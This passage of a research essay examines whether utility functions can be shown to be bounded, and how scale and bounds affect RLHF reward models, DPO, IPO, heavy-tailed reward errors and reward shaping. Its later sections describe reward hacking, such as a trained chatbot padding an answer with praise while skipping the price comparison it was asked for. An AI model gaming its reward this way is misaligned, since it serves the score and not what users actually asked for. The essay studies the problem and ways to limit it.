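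The tail of a distribution has little effect on its median, and a median exists even for a Cauchy distribution, which has no mean. In the red knot survey, median willingness to pay was $89 regardless of the highest tax. Kerr likewise found in *Dichotomous choice contingent valuation probability distributions* that the median hardly depended on the assumed distribution, while estimates of the mean varied widely.

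The median is stable because it ignores how much is at stake in the tail, and those stakes are often what matters. Parsons and Myers say that the median may help predict a vote but is no use for weighing costs against benefits. In the original shopper example, a system that used medians would buy her the apple, although a mango-lover would lose nine times as much from getting the wrong fruit as an apple-lover would.

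The median utility of two goods together can also differ from the sum of their median utilities. Suppose three utility functions are equally probable. One gives a plum a utility of 1 and a pear 0, another does the reverse, and the third gives both 0. The median utility is 0 for each fruit alone but 1 for the two together, because two of the three functions give the pair a utility of 1. The system would therefore pay for the pair but not for either fruit alone.

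Asking the person is the best remedy where it is possible, because it adds evidence instead of an assumption. In the blessed apple example, the system can ask how likely she thinks the blessing is to work, and a rough answer is enough. The probabilities in the top and bottom rows of the table differ by a factor of 100 million, so her estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten and still separate them. If she always chooses A over B, the system can offer her a choice between B for certain and a small chance of A. But if one in 1,000 is the smallest chance she can grasp, the system cannot use such questions to tell whether A is worth 1,000 times as much as B or a million times as much.

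Questions take people's time, so a system has to choose them well. Christiano and colleagues asked about the pairs of clips on which several trained reward models disagreed most, but found that this made the results worse in some tasks.

Survey answers can also have a heavy tail of their own. Only 12 percent of the population had heard of the red knot before the survey, and the average household gives about $4 to wildlife conservation programmes. Parsons and Myers conclude that many respondents did not treat the tax as real money, and that some may simply have been inclined to say yes. Someone who says yes at any price gives the same answers as someone who would really pay a very large sum for the bird.

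Repeating a question helps only to a limited extent. Suppose the system asks whether the shopper would give up an apple for a durian, and she has a 10 percent chance of answering at random. A refusal is then at most 19 times as likely if she doesn't want the durian as if she craves it. Three refusals reduce what the durian hypothesis adds to the average from 1,000 to about 0.15. If the hypothesis gave the durian a utility of 10^100 instead of a billion, she would have to refuse 74 times to bring that contribution below 1. These figures assume that her mistakes are independent, but a shopper who misunderstood the question the first time would probably misunderstand it again.

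## Whether a bound can be learned from evidence

If the shopper's utility has a limit, the limit is a fact about her preferences, so a system might discover it by asking her about gambles. It would look for a probability so low that she would prefer a small sure good to that chance of any prize, however large. Suppose her present situation has a utility of 0 and an apple has a utility of 1. If she would rather have the apple than a one-in-a-million chance of any prize, then a millionth of the best prize's utility is at most 1, so her limit is at most a million. If she would give up the apple for that chance of some prize, then the prize's utility is at least a million, and so is her limit. The system can test for a lower bound in the same way by asking about avoiding harms.

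In an online discussion, one participant concluded that their utility was bounded, because no reward would persuade them to pay $100 for a one in a googolplex chance of getting it. (A googolplex is 1 followed by 10^100 zeros.) The reasoning is valid, but the limit it establishes is a googolplex times the utility of $100, which is far too high to protect anyone from Pascal's mugging. Another participant asked how a person could know that no reward would be enough, since people sometimes discover that they care deeply about something they used to ignore, as when they become vegans for ethical reasons.

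There is serious doubt that evidence could establish a bound on utility, because the bound must hold for every possible prize and a questioner can name only finitely many. Helzner notes that finding the utilities of a list of outcomes takes at least as many gambles with known odds as there are outcomes, and that the gambles' payoffs have to differ enough. A prize that appears in none of the gambles could have any utility.

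She might also refuse because she does not believe the offer or because she ignores very small chances. A questioner can avoid small chances by using a chain of coin tosses. If a coin toss for some prize is exactly as good to her as an apple, that prize has a utility of 2. If a coin toss for a better prize is exactly as good as the first prize for certain, the better prize has a utility of 4. Twenty such steps reach a utility of about a million. If the chain stops at a prize that she would not trade for a coin toss for any other prize, however good, her limit is at most twice that prize's utility.

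However, errors build up along the chain. If each step overstates the doubling by 10 percent, the result after twenty steps is 6.7 times too high. She might also accept all twenty coin tosses but refuse the equivalent one-in-a-million gamble. No utility function fits both answers, so the questioner would have to decide which to treat as a mistake.

Current methods for eliciting utilities usually fix the ends of the scale beforehand. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) defines utility on a finite interval of outcomes, with 0 at the lower end and 1 at the upper end. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses each answer to narrow the set of possible functions. Only the true function would remain after unlimited questions, but in practice questioning stops while several functions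 are still possible, and the analyst has to choose one to represent them.

Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, infer attitudes to risk by watching someone act. They set the utility of the highest possible total reward, H, equal to H "to settle the scale". In one example H is 2, and the person prefers the first of these actions:

- a total of 2 with probability 0.1, 1.5 with probability 0.5 and 1 with probability 0.4
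- a total of 1.5 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2

With U(2) fixed at 2, her choice shows only that U(1.5) is at most two thirds of 1 + U(1). Many functions satisfy this inequality, and her choice provides no information about totals that neither action can produce. Such methods can measure a utility function's shape between two fixed ends, but they take the bound as an input.

### How little everyday choices reveal

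A simple family of utility functions makes it possible to calculate how much evidence a bound would need:

u(x) = B(1 − exp(−x/B))

Here x is a prize in dollars and B is the unknown limit. When x is much smaller than B, u(x) is almost equal to x. An apple that costs a dollar therefore has a utility of about 1 whatever B is, so all the functions use the same unit for small prizes. As x grows, u(x) approaches B. If there is no limit, u(x) equals x.

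| Prize | Utility if B = 1,000 | Utility if B = 1 billion | Utility with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.9995 | 1.0000 | 1 |
| $100 | 95.2 | 100.0 | 100 |
| $10,000 | 999.95 | 9,999.95 | 10,000 |
| $1 billion | 1,000 | 632 million | 1 billion |

A utility function with a limit of 1,000 and one with no limit differ by only 0.0005 at one dollar. If β is 1, the shopper takes a free one-dollar apple over nothing 73.096 percent of the time with the limit and 73.106 percent of the time without it. A system that began with even odds would have to observe about 120 million such choices before it could be expected to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct description.

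One question about larger stakes is far more informative. Suppose the system offers her an apple or a 1 in 2,000 chance of $10,000. The gamble has an expected utility of 5 if she has no limit and 0.5 if her limit is 1,000. According to the formula, she would refuse the gamble 1.8 percent of the time with no limit and 62 percent of the time with the limit, so a single refusal is about 35 times as likely if she has the limit. If she answers at random 10 percent of the time, it is only about 9 times as likely.

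But the same question cannot distinguish a limit of one billion from no limit, because the two functions assign $10,000 almost the same utility. To tell them apart, the system would have to ask about prizes approaching a billion dollars. The shopper may have no settled preferences about such large prizes, and nobody could pay them out to test her answers.

Even the conclusion that her limit is about 1,000 depends on the assumed curve. Leaving noise aside, her refusal shows only that $10,000 has a utility below about 2,000. If we assume only diminishing returns, each further dollar adds less than 0.2, but a billion dollars could still be worth almost 200 million apples, and her utility might have no upper bound.

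Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe the same near-straightness on a much larger scale in an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). If a limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains vast numbers of other civilisations, then everything humanity could achieve is a small change, over which a bounded function is almost a straight line. Whether the limit matters in practice then depends on remote facts, such as how many other civilisations exist, as in the Egyptology objection.

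### Averaging over possible limits

Suppose the system assigns a 99 percent probability to B being 1,000 and 1 percent to B being one billion. It can average the two functions in the local unit, or first divide each function by its own B (range normalisation). The table shows the averaged utility of a billion dollars.

| | Local unit | Range normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution from B = 1,000 | 990 | 0.990 |
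| Contribution from B = 1 billion | 6,321,206 | 0.006 |
| Averaged utility of $1 billion | 6,322,196 | 0.996 |
| Limit of the averaged function, in apples | 10,000,990 | about 1,010 |

In the local unit, nearly all of the 6.3 million comes from the unlikely function. The system values a one-in-a-million chance of a billion dollars at 6.3 apples, so it would give up an apple for that chance, even though it assigns a 99 percent probability to the chance being worth only a thousandth of an apple to her. After range normalisation, the likely function contributes nearly all of the 0.996, and the system keeps the apple.

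The bottom row comes from two kinds of average. With the local unit, the limit of the averaged function is the ordinary average of the possible limits, 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1 billion. With range normalisation, the highest value is 1 and an apple is worth about 0.00099, so the best outcome is worth about 1,010 apples. After normalisation, each function's influence on small matters is proportional to 1/B, so the function with the larger limit has almost none. A function with no limit has no finite range, so range normalisation cannot rescale it.

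Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much this choice can affect decisions about the long-term future. They divide probability equally between three utilitarian views: one with no bounds, one with only an upper bound, and one with both upper and lower bounds. They then compare two strategies. The cautious strategy has a 90 percent chance of a pleasant but modest utopia, a 5 percent chance of a near-ideal future and a 5 percent chance of extinction. The ambitious strategy has a 70 percent chance of a near-ideal future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia.

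If extinction is set at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view, the cautious strategy is much better, and the ambitious one is far worse than extinction. Under variance normalisation, the cautious strategy is only slightly better. Moorhouse and MacAskill also try setting the scale by what pairs of views have in common, such as the badness of suffering. The ambitious strategy is then far better than the cautious one.

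They reject scales based on the best or worst feasible future because these depend on how large the reachable universe happens to be. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that it was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using such a scale would have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight in decisions whose effects had not changed. This is a strong objection to range normalisation over all feasible outcomes. The local unit avoids it, but only by letting the function with the highest limit dominate every decision about very large prizes.

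### When the averaged function has a limit

With a local unit, the averaged function is bounded exactly when the expected value of B is finite. The proof has two parts.

1. For any prize x, each function's value is below its own B. The averaged utility of x is therefore below the average of B. If that average is finite, it is a bound.
2. For every B no larger than x, the function has reached at least 1 − 1/e of its limit, or about 63 percent. The averaged utility of x is therefore at least 63 percent of the part of B's average that comes from values up to x. If the full average is infinite, this part grows without limit as x does, and so does the averaged utility.

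So the system can be certain that the shopper's utility has a finite limit, yet the averaged function can have none. Suppose the chance that the limit B exceeds b is 1,000/b for every b above 1,000. Then the expected value of B is infinite, and the averaged utility of a prize grows roughly as 1,000 times the logarithm of its size, reaching about 14,400 at a billion dollars and 224,000 at 10^100 dollars. If the chance is (1,000/b)² instead, the expected value of B is 2,000, and no prize can have an averaged utility above that.

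No finite record of noisy choices can settle which case applies. As B increases, u(x) approaches x for every prize in the record, so the probability of the record approaches the positive value it would have if she had no limit. As with random slips, an expected value that was infinite before the evidence therefore stays infinite after it. Refusals can make high limits much less probable, but whether the averaged function is bounded still depends on the prior.

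Participants in an online exchange about Pascal's mugging debated the same point. One proposed choosing numbers for the best and worst possible outcomes. Another objected that even solid evidence for a bound would leave a small probability that the true bound was much higher or did not exist, so the mugger could make a larger threat. The reply was that a person can average over this uncertainty too, and that the averaged function is the one that must be bounded. According to the reply, this is "not difficult to achieve", and anyone whose average diverges never really had a bounded utility function.

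The reply is correct about which function has to be bounded, but it understates how hard the requirement is to meet. In the local unit, the expected limit is infinite if the person gives any positive probability to having no limit. She must therefore rule that possibility out completely, which no evidence would justify. Doubt can also greatly change her choices when the expected limit is finite. If she were certain that B is 1,000, she would never give up an apple for a prize with a chance below about one in 1,000. With the 1 percent doubt in the table, she might do so for any chance above about one in ten million.

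### Rabin's calibration theorem

Everyday choices could still imply a bound if they followed a certain pattern at every level of wealth. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that rejecting small gambles can imply one. *Rabin's calibration theorem revisited* (Balter, Chau and Schweizer, 2022) gives a shorter proof with tighter numbers. For example, a person's utility must be bounded above if she maximises expected utility, has diminishing returns to wealth, and would refuse a coin toss that loses $100 or gains $110 however rich she was.

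1. Because she refuses, gaining $110 adds no more utility than losing $100 removes.
2. Because returns diminish, the $100 just below her present wealth are worth at most 100/110 of the $110 just below it.
3. The next $110 are therefore worth at most 10/11 of the previous $110. Since she refuses at every level of wealth, each further $110 are worth at most 10/11 of the $110 before them.
4. Adding up these shrinking amounts gives 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11. All the money in the world is worth at most 11 times the next $110.

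If an apple is worth as much to her as the next dollar, her limit is at most 1,210 apples. Over large ranges, the curve that caps her utility has the same exponential form as the functions above, with B at about 1,150, but her possible losses grow exponentially.

The table shows what follows from refusing other small gambles at every level of wealth. The last column uses Balter and colleagues' figures.

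| Gain she refuses against a $100 loss | Upper limit on all gains, in apples | Gains she also refuses against a $1,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| $101 | 10,201 | up to $1,107 |
| $105 | 2,205 | up to $1,918 |
| $110 | 1,210 | any amount |
| $125 | 625 | any amount |

A system that treated people's caution about small bets as evidence about their utility would infer a bound that is far too low. That bound would imply that they would refuse a coin toss between losing $1,000 and gaining $1 billion, which hardly anyone would do.

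The limit depends on the assumption that she would refuse the gamble however rich she was. Suppose instead that she has $290,000 and would refuse the $110 gamble only while her wealth is between zero and $300,000. According to Balter and colleagues, she must still refuse a coin toss that would lose her $2,000 or win her $23 million. But above $300,000 her utility could rise in a straight line forever, so her refusals don't imply a bound. Nobody has observed one person's choices at every level of wealth. *Small stakes risk aversion in the laboratory* reports that when experimenters varied people's wealth within the laboratory, the results strikingly contradicted the assumption that their caution persists.

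Loss aversion explains the refusals without any bound. People often judge outcomes as gains or losses from their current position, and give losses more weight. Suppose a lost dollar counts twice as much as a gained one. The $110 gamble then scores 110 − 2 × 100 = −90, and the person refuses it at every level of wealth because she always measures gains and losses from her current wealth. She would still risk losing $1,000 for an equal chance of gaining more than $2,000. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2022), in *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, cite a meta-analysis that put average loss aversion at about 2 after correcting for several biases. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* found that people remain loss-averse when the amounts change.

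Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, show that arguments like Rabin's apply to a much wider class of theories, so dropping expected utility theory is not enough to avoid the problem. Loss aversion avoids these arguments because it uses a function of changes in wealth instead of final wealth.

In some cases, people may refuse a gamble simply because they doubt the stated odds. *Calibrating the Subjective* (2024) points out that Rabin's argument presumes objective probabilities. Someone who suspects that the coin is biased against her, and puts her chance of winning at 47 percent, expects to lose $1.30 on the $110 gamble. She would refuse it even if every dollar were worth the same to her.

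Given these replies, small-stakes caution is very weak evidence for a bound. A system must also decide whether to act on loss aversion or correct for it. If the shopper later regrets turning down good gambles, copying her refusals would not serve her well.

### Estimates from larger stakes

Economists more often describe attitudes to risk with the function C^(1−α)/(1−α), which Weitzman applied to climate policy. Utility has only an upper bound if α is above 1, and only a lower bound if α is below 1. If α is 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption and has neither bound.

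For someone who consumes $50,000 a year, extra consumption can add at most 50,000/(α − 1) apples. If α is 2, the limit is 50,000 apples, about forty times the limit from the $110 gamble.

*Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collects 1,021 estimates of α from 92 studies that infer it from how consumption changes over time in relation to investment returns. The estimates vary enormously, and the paper's 2022 version concludes that selective publication had exaggerated their average about sevenfold. Many economists assume a value, most often 10, instead of estimating one.

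| Estimate | α | Upper limit for someone consuming $50,000, in apples |
|---|---|---|
| Economics, median before correction | 1.26 | 192,000 |
| Economics, mean after correction | 1 | none |
| Finance, median before correction | 17.82 | 3,000 |
| Finance, mean after correction | 2 to 7 | 50,000 to 8,300 |

The corrected mean for α in economics is right at 1, where the upper bound on utility disappears. An α of 1.01 would give a bound of 5 million apples. But the functions with α of 1 and 1.01 differ by only about 0.3 percent in the value they assign to doubling someone's consumption, so they are hard to distinguish with ordinary data.

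Averaging doesn't help either. A system that spread its probability evenly over values of α between 1 and 2 would be certain that a limit existed. But the average of 50,000/(α − 1) over that interval is infinite, so with a local unit the averaged function would have no bound. (It would grow extraordinarily slowly.)

Game shows provide rare evidence about large prizes. In *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2012) studied contestants who faced gambles with payoffs of more than half a million dollars. An α of about 1 described the average contestant. The contestants were practically indifferent to risk when stakes were small and averse to it when stakes were large. Expected utility theory can avoid Rabin's absurd conclusions only if people behave this way. But game-show prizes are tiny compared with the outcomes that make a bound important, and an α of 1 implies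 that utility has no bound.

Raising the stakes further may also make people's choices fit a utility function less well. In *How Real is Hypothetical?*, Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues tested Allais's problem with increasing amounts of money and found more departures from expected utility as the stakes rose. Allais had expected this, and his original problem used a prize of 100 million old French francs, roughly $3.25 million today. Bombardini and Trebbi, by contrast, found that expected utility theory described their contestants' largest gambles as well as rival theories did. If Gneezy and colleagues' result holds more widely, expected utility theory is least reliable for the gambles that are most informative about a bound.

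The curvature that researchers measure may come from noise in people's thinking rather than from their utility functions. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Khaw, Li and Woodford asked people how much they would pay for lotteries of different sizes, and found that the logarithm of the price rose linearly with the logarithm of the payoff. Their model explains the prices, including how attitudes to risk changed with the stakes, entirely by the way people adapt to this noise. If the model is right, someone who seems to have diminishing returns may value every dollar equally but have trouble representing large numbers. A system that treated her curve as a preference would mistake a limit of her perception for a limit on what she wants.

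### Insensitivity to the number of people helped

People's concern for others often grows much more slowly than the number affected, and participants in online discussions have cited this as evidence that human utility is bounded. The essay *Scope Insensitivity* describes a survey about the risk from chlorinated drinking water. When the stated risk rose about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, the amount people would pay rose only from $3.78 to $15.23. In another study, multiplying the number of lives saved by ten had no effect.

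Both a bounded and an unbounded function can fit the two amounts from the water survey. The exponential curve has a limit of $15.23, which means that people would pay at most that much to avoid certain death. A power curve, in which willingness to pay grows as the risk to the power 0.22, fits equally well and has no limit, but it puts the price of avoiding certain death at only about $56. Neither result is believable, so the answers are poor evidence of how much people value their lives, and they can't show whether that value has a bound.

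*Numbing or sensitization?*, by Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, describes a 1997 study which found that people would rather save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 than 4,500 out of 250,000. A bounded function of the number of deaths could explain this, because each death would matter less as the total rose. But the logarithm of the number of deaths, which is unbounded, could also explain it, since it makes the first rescue about 29 times as valuable as the second.

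People also may not endorse these answers. Dickert and colleagues (2015), in *Scope insensitivity*, describe a model in which each life saved counts for less than the previous one. They link insensitivity to a collapse of compassion when there are many victims, and consider the resulting use of resources suboptimal. *Potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity* studied a possible correction with 3,442 participants, who acted as policymakers. In unit asking, people first say how much they would do for one person or other unit in need, and then how much they would do for several. Anyone who uses this method to improve decisions assumes that the uncorrected answers contain a mistake, and a bound inferred from those answers would build the same mistake into the system.

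### What the designer still has to assume

Evidence can determine much of a utility function within the range of outcomes that people can consider carefully. Choices between lotteries show how quickly returns diminish in that range. When someone accepts a small chance of a prize, the choice puts a minimum on that prize's utility, and any upper bound on the function must be at least that high. A refusal puts a maximum only on the utility of the prizes offered.

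For decisions within the tested range, the utility function's shape beyond that range may not matter. If no option can produce more than $10,000, a function with a limit of one million gives $10,000 a utility of 9,950, and a function with no limit gives it 10,000, so the two would rarely lead to different decisions. Even a prior with an infinite expected limit is harmless here, because in the local unit no function in the exponential family gives $10,000 a utility above 10,000.

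Beyond that range, the designer has to choose how the curve continues, how much probability to give to very high limits, and what unit to use when averaging the possibilities. Freeman's fixed range of integers determines some of these choices by excluding high limits. A designer can instead keep a range of possible limits and check whether the system's decision changes under different priors. If it does, asking more questions about apples will not settle which decision the system should make.

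## Scale and bounds in reward models trained on human comparisons

Developers of chatbots meet the problems of scale and bounds whenever they train a reward model. The model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a score instead of a next word. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average, over all the pairs of answers that people have labelled with a preference, of

loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

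where r is the score and σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)) is the noisy-choice formula with β set to 1. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.31 if the preferred answer leads by 1, and 1.31 if it trails by 1. The fit can be rough. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a reward model that agreed with about 70 percent of the labels in their test set.

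In the second stage, developers train a chatbot to write answers that score highly, but the scores are only a substitute for what people want. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, this training can also push the chatbot towards answers that were rare or absent in the comparisons. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues in which true quality first rose and then fell as training against a reward model continued, a pattern known as reward hacking. In one of Fu and colleagues' runs, a user asked for a price comparison between the Caribbean and Las Vegas. The trained model praised the Caribbean's beaches, resorts and snorkelling at length but never compared prices.

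To limit the damage, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that training maximises

average score − τ · KL

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has drifted from the starting model. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model, averaged over the trained model's answers. The constant τ sets the strength of the penalty on this drift.

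### Score size and penalty strength

The best possible model under this objective gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/τ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) builds on this standard result. The score r and τ appear in this result only as a ratio, much as β and the utility difference appear only as a product in the noisy-choice formula.

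Suppose the starting model gives answer A 20 percent of the time and answer B 80 percent, and A scores 2 points more than B. With τ at 1, training multiplies the odds of A by exp(2), or about 7.4, and A's share rises to 65 percent. Multiplying every score by ten adds no information about what people prefer, and if τ is also raised to 10, A's share is again 65 percent. But if τ stays at 1, training multiplies the odds of A by exp(20), and B appears about once in 120 million answers.

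The effect of a bound depends on τ in the same way. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, training can multiply the odds between two answers by at most exp(1/τ). This limit is about 2.7 when τ is 1, about 22,000 when τ is 0.1, and about 10^87 when τ is 0.005, the value Fu and colleagues used in their main comparison. When the penalty is that weak, the bound hardly restricts which model is best.

### When every label agrees

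The loss for a pair keeps falling as the preferred answer's lead grows, from 0.31 at a lead of 1 to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. If every label favours the same answer, no finite lead fits best, as with the shopper who always chose A. Labels are also often unanimous by chance, even when people disagree. If 80 percent of people prefer an answer, three labels will all favour it about half the time, and a single label is always unanimous. Hahami and colleagues note that such labels don't distinguish a preference held by 51 percent of people from one held by 99 percent, which makes the scores a poor guide to how confident anyone should be.

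In 2017, Christiano and colleagues limited their reward models' scores by penalising large weights. They adjusted the penalty so that the loss on comparisons held back from training stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training data. Because the comparisons left the scale arbitrary, they chose a convenient one, shifting the scores to an average of 0 and rescaling them to a fixed standard deviation. This was 1 for simulated robots and 0.05 for Atari games, which let them keep the training settings they used with the real game score. They also combined several reward models by normalising each one separately and then averaging them. This resembles the variance normalisation that MacAskill and colleagues defend for moral theories, but Christiano and colleagues didn't have to argue that the functions deserved equal weight, since all of them were estimates of the same thing.

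The assumption that people answer at random 10 percent of the time changes how strongly a wrong label affects training. Suppose the model scores A 10 points above B, and a labeller picks B by mistake. Without the assumption, the loss is 10, and the label pulls the scores together about as strongly as any label can. With it, the loss is 3, and the pull is less than a thousandth as strong. The assumption doesn't bound the scores, because a larger lead still fits unanimous labels slightly better.

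Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. The best model multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/τ), so a developer can infer an answer's score from how much its probability has changed. DPO substitutes this implied score into the loss above and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland et al., 2024; first released in October 2023) showed that when labels are unanimous, DPO's implied score difference has to become infinite. The rejected answer's probability then has to fall to zero however large the penalty weight τ is, so the penalty has no effect. Standard training is less exposed because the reward model has its own regularisation, which keeps it from fitting the labels perfectly. DPO loses that protection because it doesn't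 train a separate reward model.

Azar and colleagues traced the problem to the quantity that both methods maximise. When the noisy-choice formula holds, a score difference is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one answer to the other. Raising a preference from 50 to 60 percent adds 0.4 to this quantity, while raising one from 99 to 99.9 percent adds 2.3. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability itself. An answer's reward is the average probability that people prefer it to an answer from a fixed comparison model, so it lies between 0 and 1. (This is a Borda count in which the comparison model supplies the alternatives.)

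If two answers are equally likely at the start and everyone prefers the first, the first beats a random draw from the two 75 percent of the time and the second does so 25 percent of the time, counting a tie as half a win. These rewards differ by 0.5, so the first answer's final probability is σ(0.5/τ).

| τ | First answer's probability under IPO | Under DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 100% |
| 1 | 62% | 100% |
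| 0.1 | 99.3% | 100% |

IPO trains the chatbot until the log-odds between the preferred and rejected answers have moved by 1/(2τ) from their starting value. Azar and colleagues tested it only on toy problems with three or four possible answers. When an answer had never won a comparison, DPO reduced its probability to zero at every setting of τ, while IPO kept it closer to its starting value when the penalty was strong.

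A model can reach the fixed target and still give the worse answer more often than the better one, a problem that *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) identifies. If τ is 0.1, the target is a shift of 5 in log-odds. Suppose the starting model is 403 times as likely to give the worse answer as the better one, a log-odds of −6. After fitting the IPO loss perfectly, the model ends at −1 and still gives the worse answer 2.7 times as often.

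Later researchers mostly built on IPO's objective. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) studied a version that keeps collecting comparisons of the chatbot's new answers. According to *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), minimising the IPO loss on these new comparisons amounts to finding an equilibrium of a game the model plays against itself, which connects IPO to the Nash learning that Gölz and colleagues analysed. The same paper extends IPO to constrained problems. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses a variant for safety training and repeats the original reason for using IPO, that DPO's unbounded implied reward can overwhelm the penalty.

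### Errors with heavy tails

Even a well-chosen penalty may fail if a few answers receive enormous scores by mistake. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the score as true utility plus an error and study how the error's tail affects training. They call a tail heavy if it shrinks more slowly than every decaying exponential. This definition is broader than the one used for the durian because it includes errors with a finite average.

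Their main theorem is that if the scores of the starting model's answers have a heavy upper tail and a finite average, then for any target score and any drift limit above zero, some model has an average score above the target while staying within the limit. Such a model gives extreme answers a small probability. In the table, one error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ and the other with probability exp(−x). In each row, the trained model produces errors above a threshold just often enough to raise the average score by at least 10.

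| Threshold | How often the trained model exceeds it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain in score requires less and less drift as the errors become rarer and larger. In the last row, the average score has risen by more than 10, but people would notice no improvement because the chatbot gives its usual answers 99.999 percent of the time. If the true utilities have a light tail, average utility returns to no more than the starting model's as the drift shrinks to zero, even as the average score grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

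With light tails, a limit on drift also limits the gain in score. If the errors are also independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises true utility without limit. This can fail if the errors depend on utility. Suppose errors are large for ordinary answers, whose utilities lie between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. Selecting answers with ever higher scores then mostly finds ordinary answers with large positive errors, so average utility levels off at 1 or less.

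To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chatbot. The chatbot's texts had roughly bell-shaped scores, and so did the random strings under the Pythia model. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings that Starling overrated. A chatbot that produced the best one 1 percent of the time would raise its average score by less than 0.03, a very small gain for a KL of about 13.

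This result is reassuring about two fairly small models, but a light-tailed score only suggests a light-tailed error, and no search can cover every possible text. The result also means that heavy tails probably don't explain the reward hacking researchers already see. Kwa and colleagues think the likelier cause is that errors depend on utility, so the features that wrongly raise the reward also make answers worse.

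These strange models are only one family among many with high scores, and the theorem does not show that training will find them. Bounding each answer's score rules them out, because a rare answer can then contribute little to the average. Bounding the average score instead makes the problem worse. Rare enormous scores can push the average to its ceiling with almost no drift from the starting model, and after that the only way to improve the objective is to move closer to the starting model. Every nearly optimal model then has about the same utility as the starting model.

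Kwa and colleagues also warn against bounding a correct reward. Financial returns have heavy tails, so clipping a trading system's profits would remove its incentive to seek larger gains or avoid larger losses beyond the clipping limits.

### Passing scores through a bounded curve

Fu and colleagues looked for a transformation of the scores that would prevent reward hacking in ordinary training. They proposed two principles. The reward used in training should have a bound, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares each answer with reference answers that the starting model gives to the same prompt, and uses

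σ(r − r_reference)

as the reward, averaged over the references. This is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new answer. An answer level with the reference gets 0.5. A lead of 5 gives 0.993, and a lead of 10 gives 0.99995.

Fu and colleagues' explanation is that very large rewards destabilize the predictions of the critic, a second network that estimates how much reward is still to come. PPO, a standard training algorithm, uses these predictions to decide which changes to make. In support, they prove that the variance of the total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With their γ of 0.999, this limit is a million, which is far too loose to explain anything about a reward between 0 and 1, so the evidence comes from the experiments rather than the proof.

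In the main comparison, they trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, on about 33,000 examples with PPO. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the results. The table gives each trained model's win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test prompts, after adjusting for length.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unshaped scores | 0.1% |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% |
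| Separate scores for length and quality | 0.0% |
| Extra regularisation of the reward model | 0.0% |
| Subtracting the running mean, dividing by the running standard deviation | 0.0% |
| Clipping to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Range normalisation with the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Logarithm of a shifted σ, bounded only above | 47.6% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

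Clipping failed even though it limits the reward at every moment. A likely reason is that its limits follow the running mean, so the ceiling rises with the chatbot's scores. Range normalisation did nearly as well as PAR after one pass through the data, but its win rate fell during a second pass, while PAR's held steady. The position of the curve also matters, since applying σ to the raw score without first subtracting a reference score worked substantially worse. A single reference answer was enough.

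These figures probably exaggerate the importance of the bound. Training with unshaped scores failed almost completely under a very weak penalty. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues found that raising the penalty strength from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced reward hacking, much as a lower ceiling on scores did. Since only the ratio of scores to penalty affects the best model, a stronger penalty might have rescued some of the methods that scored zero.

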